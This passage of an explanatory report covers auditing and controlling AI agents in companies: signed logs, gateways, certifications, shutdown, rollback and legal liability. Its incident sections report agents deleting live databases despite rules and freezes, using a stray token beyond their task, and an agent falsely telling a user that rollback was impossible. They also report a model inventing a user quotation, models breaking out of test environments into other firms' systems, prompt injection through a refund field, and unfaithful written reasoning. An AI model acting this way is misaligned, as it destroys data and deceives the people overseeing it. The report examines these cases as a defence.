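Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_i$ and $h_{i-1}$ are the codes of this entry and the previous one. If someone changes "$620" to "$420" in the March record, the codes for that entry and all later ones no longer match those stored. The person could recalculate them all, so a stronger system also signs the entries with a secret key, which lets anyone check the signature but only the key's holder create it.

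Nian and colleagues rate the protection of records from 0 to 3. An ordinary editable database scores 0, a log that only accepts new entries scores 1, a hash-linked log scores 2 and a signed log scores 3. Only two of the 11 earlier approaches they compare make tampering with records detectable. Amazon's CloudTrail can produce signed hourly summaries containing the hashes of its log files, which a customer can use to detect changes to the files after delivery.

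Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an operator with access to both the database of signed records and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Someone with an earlier copy could prove the change but not prevent it. The company could therefore send its outside auditor the latest code every evening. This would also reveal whether someone had deleted the most recent entries, since a shortened chain can look valid on its own.

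A log with a valid chain can still be incomplete. If an agent pays a refund through a connection that bypasses the gateway, the gateway won't record it. A signed entry can also be false, for example if the model supplied the wrong order date. Oswal and Cadeddu add that an attacker might replace part of the agent's software or alter a tool's description. The log would then accurately record permitted actions by an agent that was no longer the one the company had approved.

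### Evidence that companies can build better logs

Nian and colleagues tested whether detailed records would slow agents down, using Aegis, a checkpoint that some of them had built. Aegis examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-linked log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer wouldn't notice the difference.

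Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. But the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and 48 are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 6 per cent. The delay may grow when many agents act at once. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that if each signed entry must wait for the previous one, requests form a queue. Signing entries later avoids the queue but leaves a short period in which someone could alter an entry unnoticed.

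Nian and colleagues also argue that many agents lack the basic security that trustworthy records require. Their own scanner reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical, but only 134 of the 617 were in its highest confidence class. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The results provide little evidence about logging, because the scanner looked for security flaws and didn't measure what the projects record. Most of the projects came from academic research, and the scan didn't cover any commercial agent platform.

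Their remaining experiments tested a method that could help an auditor identify which agent wrote what when the logs are gone. As each agent writes, the method slightly changes the agent's word choices to leave a hidden statistical pattern. Someone with the right key can later use the pattern to work out which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text fragments correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its success rate in identifying agents was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to about 4 per cent for other methods.

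That is too low to establish which agent sent the $620. The method also has to be in place before the dispute. A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't control how the model chooses its words. The method can identify the author of a text but can't recover a missing approval or the amount of a payment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three sets of evidence come from their own tools and that they haven't carried out a complete audit of a working system.

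### Are an agent's reasons evidence?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store it. Suppose the log for 2 March contains the sentence "The customer confirmed the new account by phone." The log proves that the model wrote this sentence, but not that the call took place or that the model chose the account for that reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when a model changed its answer to match it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe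 today's agents. But the user quotation that Fable 5.1 made up during Anthropic's internal use shows that a much newer model can still give a false account of its authority to act.

Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. The auditor can look for the phone call in the company's telephone records and search for the new account number in everything the agent read before the payment. If the number appears in the "reason for return" field alongside instructions to use it, prompt injection is a likely explanation.

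The company can test this explanation by running the agent again on a copy of the payment system. A single rerun would prove little because the same model can act differently on the same input, so the company might run the case 50 times with the suspicious text and 50 times without it. If the agent pays the new account in 45 of the runs with the text and none of the runs without it, the text almost certainly influences the choice. The company can run this test only if it has kept the original inputs, instructions and tool results and can still use the same version of the model.

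### Keeping enough evidence without keeping everything

Such a test requires far more data than checking the approval rule does. The customer's message may mention an illness, and tool results may contain her address and other purchases. Full logs for every refund would create a second collection of sensitive data, which conflicts with the GDPR's requirement to keep no more personal data than necessary. If the company redacts everything, as in Amazon's sample record, it loses the facts an auditor needs.

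A company can store the two kinds of information separately. The main log could keep the refund amount, order number, approver, rule version and a code for the recipient's account. The full messages could go into another store that fewer people can open, and be deleted sooner. When a customer disputes a refund, the company would suspend deletion for that case.

The main log could also contain a hash of each message, so that an auditor can later check whether a copy is genuine. For short data, such as account numbers, the system should add a secret random value before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could try every possible account number until one produced the same hash. If the company keeps personal details outside the hash-linked log, it can delete them without breaking the chain.

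Oswal and Cadeddu's system is stricter when an agent attempts an undefined action. It stores the names of the inputs, such as "recipient" and "amount", but never their values, because nobody has decided which are sensitive. It also keeps one entry for each kind of action instead of one per attempt, since an agent that keeps retrying could fill the log. Leaving out the values protects privacy, but an auditor couldn't tell from the entry whose account an agent had tried to change. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

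### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about their controls with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines those controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security and may also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

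A platform provider's report might cover how it restricts its own employees' access to customers' data, but not whether the payments company switched on tool-call logging, left its policies in LOG_ONLY mode or allowed an agent to approve its own payments. SOC 2 reports usually list the controls that customers must operate themselves, but the provider's auditor doesn't test these. A SOC 1 report is often more relevant to a listed company's accounts because it deals with controls that affect customers' financial reporting, though it also depends on customers operating their own controls.

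ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means an outside body has found that the organisation has a system for setting policies, assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting problems. The certificate covers only the activities named in its scope, and it doesn't certify that a particular agent follows its rules.

A vendor's audit reports may not cover every service a customer uses. Microsoft states that Agent 365 is not yet one of its "Core Online Services" but runs on services that are, and that those services undergo SOC and ISO audits. The audits give customers some assurance about the underlying systems, but not about how well the newer features work. Customers should check whether a report lists the service they use, which months it covers and what exceptions the auditor found.

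Developers publish less about safety tests than about compliance. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. All but five had a documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and some have released much more since then.

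A customer can ask for the missing information before signing a contract. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with six questions for vendors, one for each of their conditions and one about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample answers for Aegis, they say it records only part of the chain of responsibility and has no built-in way to recover lost logs.

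## Where do the controls fail to reach?

A gateway can refuse only the calls that pass through it, and a log can cover only the systems connected to it. In three well-known failures, an agent had more access to live systems than its task required. All three agents were working on software, not paying refunds, but their companies depended on permissions, approval steps and backups, as the payments company does. In a fourth case, no agent made a mistake, but attackers stole the access tokens of an AI chat tool.

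### PocketOS: a credential in the wrong file

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in a post the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent came across login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a credential to do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without knowing that it could also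 be used to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for IBM, reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules both forbade the agent to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane calls it a confession.

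On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they had disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. The company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery and interpreted Railway's post as admitting that the company was partly to blame.

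Crane writes that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone might have protected the live data. But the tokens Abdelwahab describes don't limit which operations are allowed, so Crane's complaint is at least partly right.

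### Replit: a freeze that blocked nothing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent still deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

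The freeze was evidently an instruction, not a technical block. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was working on a planning-only mode in which the agent could not change the code. He also said an agent working in development should never have been able to delete live data, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to posts quoted by LatestLY. A *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says instead that Replit recovered the data. The two accounts can both be true, since the rollback was a Replit feature. NDTV reported that Masad offered a refund and promised an investigation.

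Lemkin could have lost the data by believing the agent. After an incident, a company should check the damage and the available backups itself, because the agent may be wrong about both.

### Amazon's Kiro: a dispute about the cause

In December 2025, an Amazon service that shows customers their cloud costs failed in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. They said Kiro had concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved had not required it.

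Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The company had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and didn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

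These explanations are compatible, because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, as Amazon rightly says, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Whether there was a second outage is also disputed. Amazon employees told the newspaper that another AI tool had caused one earlier, and Amazon initially said that "in both instances" the cause was user error. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements can both be true only if the second event happened but did not affect AWS.

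### Salesloft Drift: an attack on an integration

Drift is an AI chat tool from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce systems, so Salesloft held tokens that gave access to their data. Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens, as McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* explains.

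From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) found that they then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens as coming from Drift, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in its core platform. Tokens tied to a private key, like Google's agent tokens, would have been useless to the attackers without that key. Narrower permissions might also have limited the loss, since a chat tool for sales enquiries rarely needs to export thousands of support cases.

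On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also accessed a very small number of Google email accounts through Drift. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Replacing the tokens prevented further access but could not recover the stolen data.

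### Credentials an agent can find

A credential vault protects only the credentials stored in it. If a developer saved a token in a file two years ago, an agent that can read the file can use the token. Support records can also contain credentials, which is why the Drift attackers searched them. If an employee of the payments company once pasted a database password into a customer's case, the refund agent might read it while looking for an order number.

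Larsen and colleagues advise affected companies to search their connected systems for exposed credentials and replace any they find. The payments company could do this before it gives an agent access to a new set of files. It should also choose tokens that expire quickly and cover only one task. If PocketOS's token had allowed only changes to web addresses, the agent could still have found it but could not have used it to delete the database.

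### Calls that bypass the gateway

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case the deletion was accidental. But the agent sent its request directly to an older programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay there.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use a newer Railway connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and writes that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. The newer connection also wouldn't have stopped this agent from using the old token it had found.

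Amazon's and Google's gateways have the same limitation. If the refund agent can run code, reach the internet and find a payment credential, it can send money without going through the gateway. The payments company can block the agent's other network connections. It can also configure the payment system to accept refund requests only from the gateway, which would also stop unknown agents. Crane similarly argues that the systems carrying out an action must enforce the rules.

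Network barriers can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to leave a closed test environment and break into another company, Hugging Face, to get answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models entered other organisations' live systems during tests, and one went unnoticed for months. These were tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often an office agent would do this, but they are a reason for companies to test their network barriers and watch for connections that the barriers should have blocked.

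### Agents nobody registered

Railway's system handled the PocketOS request like any other authenticated command. The token didn't identify the sender as an agent, so a rule for agents would have had no effect. Entra's agent rules also have no effect when a program signs in with an API key.

An employee can start an AI agent on a laptop, or connect a chat tool to customer records in a few clicks. The agent may have no sponsor, policies or audit trail, and it may keep running after the employee leaves. *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, recommends that companies keep a formal inventory of agents and manage each one as an identity from creation to removal.

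A survey of departments will miss agents that people have forgotten or don't think of as agents. The payments company can also check which outside applications hold tokens for its customer database, which computers connect to model developers' services, and which AI subscriptions appear in expense claims. It can then register each agent it finds or cut off that agent's access. These checks may miss agents that employees run from private accounts on private devices, so the company's most sensitive systems should refuse requests from unknown software.

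### Backups the same credential can delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent cannot delete it. The PocketOS agent removed the data and the ordinary backups with one request. Railway's off-site copies survived because customers' tokens did not give access to them, but Crane did not know whether Railway could use those copies.

The payments company should keep a backup of its data in a separate account whose credentials no agent can reach, and prevent anyone, even an administrator, from deleting it for a set period. It should also practise restoring the data. If it backs up nightly, it could lose up to a day of refund records, compared with the three months of reservations PocketOS initially lost.

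### When an agent passes work to another agent

Responsibility can be unclear even when one agent does all the work. James Cook of IBM told Aquino about an agent that explains the rules on parental leave, calculates an employee's eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If the answer is wrong, HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process could be responsible. When several agents share the task, the company may also lose information at each handoff.

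Suppose Marta asks a payments company's agent to handle a refund for headphones that arrived broken, and the agent asks a courier's agent whether the parcel was damaged on the way. The courier can't accept Marta's token, because the payments company's identity service issued it for a different system. The refund agent therefore signs in with an account the courier gave the payments company. From then on, the courier's systems have the name of a business customer, but not Marta's name or any record of what she asked for.

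The session usually ends at the same point, so the courier's gateway doesn't receive the refund agent's earlier tool calls and can't apply a rule that depends on them. Even within Amazon's cloud, Dogwood can't follow a session from one account or region to another. If the refund agent has read a confidential file and passes on part of the content, the warning that it read the file may not be passed on too.

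Normally, nobody can see the whole path:

| Who | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| Payments company | Marta's request, its own agent's steps, the question to the courier and the reply |
| Courier | The question, its own agent's steps and the reply |
| Each platform provider | Activity on its own platform, as far as its contracts allow |
| Each model developer | The text sent to its model, if it keeps it |

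The evidence in the Drift theft was also split among companies. A customer's Salesforce log could show unusual activity by the Drift connection, but evidence of how the attackers got the tokens was in Salesloft's systems, and Google had information about the email accounts.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, partly solves this problem. It lets a token name both the person and the chain of programs that have acted for that person. The receiving system is allowed to consider only the person and the latest program when deciding whether to grant access, so the earlier names help an investigator but don't restrict access. Between companies, the method works only if the courier trusts the service that issued the token.

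Even with complete logs, two companies can each follow their own rules and produce a bad result together. The payments company's agent might refund €120 for the headphones while the shop's agent sends a free replacement. The customer gets both, though neither agent exceeds its limit. To prevent this, the companies could attach one claim number to every request and agree that only one of them decides on the remedy. Within a company, agents with a shared record can also copy each other's rule-breaking, as Vaid found in experiments.

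The payments company should treat the courier's reply as outside text that might contain planted instructions. It should keep the final payment check in its own systems and make sure its contract gives it access to the courier's logs after a dispute.

### Stopping an agent

Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once it began, because the agent needed only one request. Stopping an agent is useful when it causes damage in many steps, such as a series of wrong refunds, or when it tries to repair its first mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing aid company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make things worse by taking further actions based on a wrong decision.

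Revoking an agent's tokens doesn't always stop it immediately. Many systems issue both an access token and a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. If an administrator revokes only the refresh token, the current access token may keep working until it expires. In the earlier overnight example, the agent issues a €190 refund every 96 seconds, so an access token valid for another hour would allow 37 more refunds, worth about €7,000.

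The payments company should therefore start with the systems that carry out the actions:

1. Block the agent's requests at the payment system and the gateway.
2. Disable its identity and revoke both kinds of token.
3. Replace any fixed keys it could have read, since disabling the identity doesn't affect them.
4. Cancel its queued tasks, scheduled payments and any work it has passed to other agents.
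5. Tell outside companies that are still acting on its requests.
6. Save the logs and list every action that may be only half finished.

The third step is easy to neglect. The Drift attackers searched the stolen data for other companies' passwords and keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel those credentials, so each affected organisation had to find and replace them.

A company needs to know who may stop an agent at night and what will break when they do. If a refund agent also sends legally required notices to customers, blocking all its access stops those notices too. Separate permissions for payments and messages would let an employee stop the refunds while the notices continue.

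American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to IDC, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of certain AI systems over catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A faulty refund agent doesn't pose a catastrophic risk, so the company that owns it would still need its own way to shut the agent down.

### Undoing what an agent has done

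After stopping an agent, the company has to deal with the actions the agent has completed. Some are easy to reverse, but for others the company can only try to limit the harm.

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a customer's address | Restore the old address from the log | A parcel already on its way |
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup | Loss of everything entered since the backup |
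| Sending a refund | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The recipient may have withdrawn the money |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Reopen the application | Someone else may have the job |
| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | No way to be sure that no copy exists |

Restoring one system from a backup can leave its records inconsistent with those in other systems. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment processor Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. This problem could be more expensive for the payments company. If it restored last night's refund records, today's refunds would appear unpaid even though the bank had sent the money, and the agent might pay them all again. The company should keep the agent switched off until someone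 has compared the restored records with the bank's.

A delay helps only if someone notices the action in time to cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay would be plenty for a live database, since customers complain within minutes. But if an agent deleted an archive on a Friday afternoon, the delay would end on Sunday afternoon, before most office staff returned. Railway could use a longer delay for data that people rarely open.

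Delays work less well when a customer is waiting for money. The payments company could pay small refunds to the original card at once and hold transfers to new accounts for a day. For actions that can't be remedied, such as sending a confidential file, the company needs a policy or an approval step before the agent acts. Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation the agent can't complete itself, for example through a text message to an employee. This is sensible for deleting a database, which happens rarely, but requiring it for every change would cause approval fatigue.

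### What the surveys can tell a company

IDC writes that 60 per cent of security leaders lack basic controls to contain agents and that 35 per cent cannot shut down a rogue agent. It is unclear whether these figures are representative, because the article, by IDC's director of content marketing, doesn't give the number of respondents, who they were or how the question defined "rogue". Respondents with no agents might also have answered that they couldn't shut one down. The figures can't be used to estimate how many companies would fail to shut down an agent, but they are a reason for a company to test its own shutdown procedure.

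*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), a story linked to the software vendor Dataiku, reports an even more striking result. The headline can't describe UK businesses as a whole, because only 32 per cent of businesses in the government's survey from early 2026 used any kind of AI, and far fewer probably used agents. The respondents must have come from a narrower group, probably larger companies or companies that already used agents. "Gone rogue" could also mean anything from a wrong email to a deleted database.

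*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera's summary of the research doesn't explain where it looked for cases, what it counted as damage or how it confirmed each one, all of which affect the total. The collection may be useful for finding kinds of failure to test, but estimating how likely those failures are would also require the number of agent runs the cases came from.

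### Why no reliable incident rate exists

Nobody has a complete count of agent runs, and most companies have little reason to publish their failures. The Kiro case became public about two months after it happened because employees talked to a newspaper. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses themselves. Coding agents may dominate the public cases partly because software developers are more likely to post about failures. Small losses also get uneven coverage. SC Media UK reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled links between Windows folders, but a company that restores such files from a backup may never mention the loss.

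Even a widely reported incident may not involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality show after losing the edited season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted it from the production company's server. TV4 confirmed a technical failure but said it knew of no AI involvement. Euronews described the claim as disputed the same day. Two days later, TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) then reported the broadcaster's denial. Whether a researcher counts this as an agent incident depends on whether they rely on the first article or accept TV4's explanation.

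Classifying incidents causes similar problems. CyberScoop's headline accurately linked the Drift thefts to a "third-party AI agent," but someone counting headlines could record hundreds of agent failures when the agent had not failed. Even a careful researcher would have to decide whether to count Drift as one incident or more than 700.

Public databases depend on these reports. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both list PocketOS, so adding their totals would count it twice. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. Retellings can also introduce errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, but according to Crane's own account, it was a Railway token.

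A company can measure its own incident rate more reliably because it knows how many tasks its agents have completed. The payments company could define an incident as any payment or disclosure that breaks its rules, check a random sample of tasks each month, and count near misses separately. The result would apply only to its own agents and controls, but it could show whether a new model or policy had made the agents safer.

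## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm?

Suppose the payments company's incident count jumps one month because its refund agent has been searching for customers by surname and taking the first result. The agent has paid 400 refunds of €120 to the wrong people, €48,000 in all. Every payment was below the €200 limit, and the company had never written a policy requiring refunds to go to the original card.

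The company now has to work out who owes money to the 400 customers still waiting, whether its suppliers must share the cost, and which employee should be held responsible for the mistake. These are separate questions, because a company can owe every customer in full, recover nothing from its suppliers and find that no single employee was at fault.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, as a lawyer does when settling a case for a client. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes four elements of this relationship from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. The principal agrees that the agent should act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has the right to control the agent, and the agent agrees to the arrangement or does the work.

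The refund agent resembles a legal agent in some ways, since it works for the company and under its control. But it isn't a person, so it can't own money, owe anyone loyalty or be a defendant in court. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

If a clerk with no authority to sell property "sold" a company's head office, the company could usually reject the sale, and the buyer might sue the clerk. If an AI agent made an unauthorized deal, the company might still argue that nobody could reasonably have believed the agent had the power to make it, but the company can't pass the liability to the agent, because software can't be sued.

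### Contracts that no employee has read

American law addressed part of this question long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include a simple ordering program. Minnesota's version, in the *Automated Transactions* section of its statutes, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one.

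Suppose the payments company's American branch has an agent that buys office equipment. If the agent orders 40 laptops from a supplier's sales agent and the supplier's agent accepts, the branch may have to pay for them even though no employee saw the order. The branch can't cancel the order just because a program placed it.

Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, which has rules about mistakes. If the agent ordered 40,000 laptops for an office of 60 people, the supplier would have reason to suspect an error, and a court might release the branch from the contract. The drafters assumed programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

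The section doesn't let the 400 wrong recipients keep the money. A company that pays someone by mistake can normally demand the money back, though a recipient who has spent it in good faith may have a defence. The company still owes the right customers, so it has to pay another €48,000 straight away and try to recover the first €48,000 from the recipients.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling about a company's AI also concerns a refund. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare.

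In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it effectively treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

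Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. That claim required proof that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was weak. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms it relied on. A company with records of careful testing could at least argue that it wasn't negligent. But the payments company owes the 400 refunds however careful it was. The "separate entity" argument would probably be even weaker for an agent that sends the company's money using the company's credentials.

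### Workday and the liability of suppliers

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

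Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a supplier can be such an agent if employers hand over a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, rather than the software it allegedly used to do the work.

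Lin tested the theory on a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the supplier, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet maker whose software an employer uses to filter out older workers. The spreadsheet maker hasn't taken over any part of the hiring decision.

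In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held a supplier is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse permission for further group claims. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says each employer configures the features and decides whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most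 of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would be stronger if it included actual rejection rates. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Chang would decide whether a supplier is the employer's agent by how much of the hiring decision it makes. A supplier would be an agent if its system rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their applications, but not if it only provides a searchable list of candidates. Chang would also treat suppliers of tools that make recommendations as agents if recruiters almost never overrule the tool, even if they are formally free to do so. A supplier's liability would then depend partly on how carefully its customers' recruiters review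 the recommendations, which the supplier can influence but not control.

If the payments company bought a finished screening agent, rejected applicants in the United States might therefore sue both the company and the supplier. If the company instead built its own agent on a general-purpose platform and wrote the scoring instructions, the platform provider would look more like the maker of the spreadsheet. The theory probably doesn't apply to the refunds in either case, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws.

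### A 2026 ruling on an agent that acts

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that carries out tasks on websites, whereas Air Canada's chatbot gave information and Workday's tools allegedly sorted job applicants. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can search Amazon for products at a user's request. Amazon sued under the main American law against computer hacking, which punishes accessing a computer without authorization.

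A lower court blocked the assistant, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They treated the assistant as the user's tool. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

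As in *Moffatt*, the court did not treat software as a separate party, but its ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for negligence and other civil wrongs.

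The ruling depended on the technical design, in which the user's own browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) notes that the outcome might change if the supplier's servers contacted the website directly. Agents on enterprise platforms usually run on the provider's servers, so neither the provider nor its customer should assume that this ruling settles which of them "accesses" an outside system.

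### When the company took reasonable care

The 400 customers don't have to prove negligence to get their refunds, but other people might. Suppose the refund agent wrongly reports a customer to a fraud register and a bank then refuses her a mortgage. Under negligence law, she would usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

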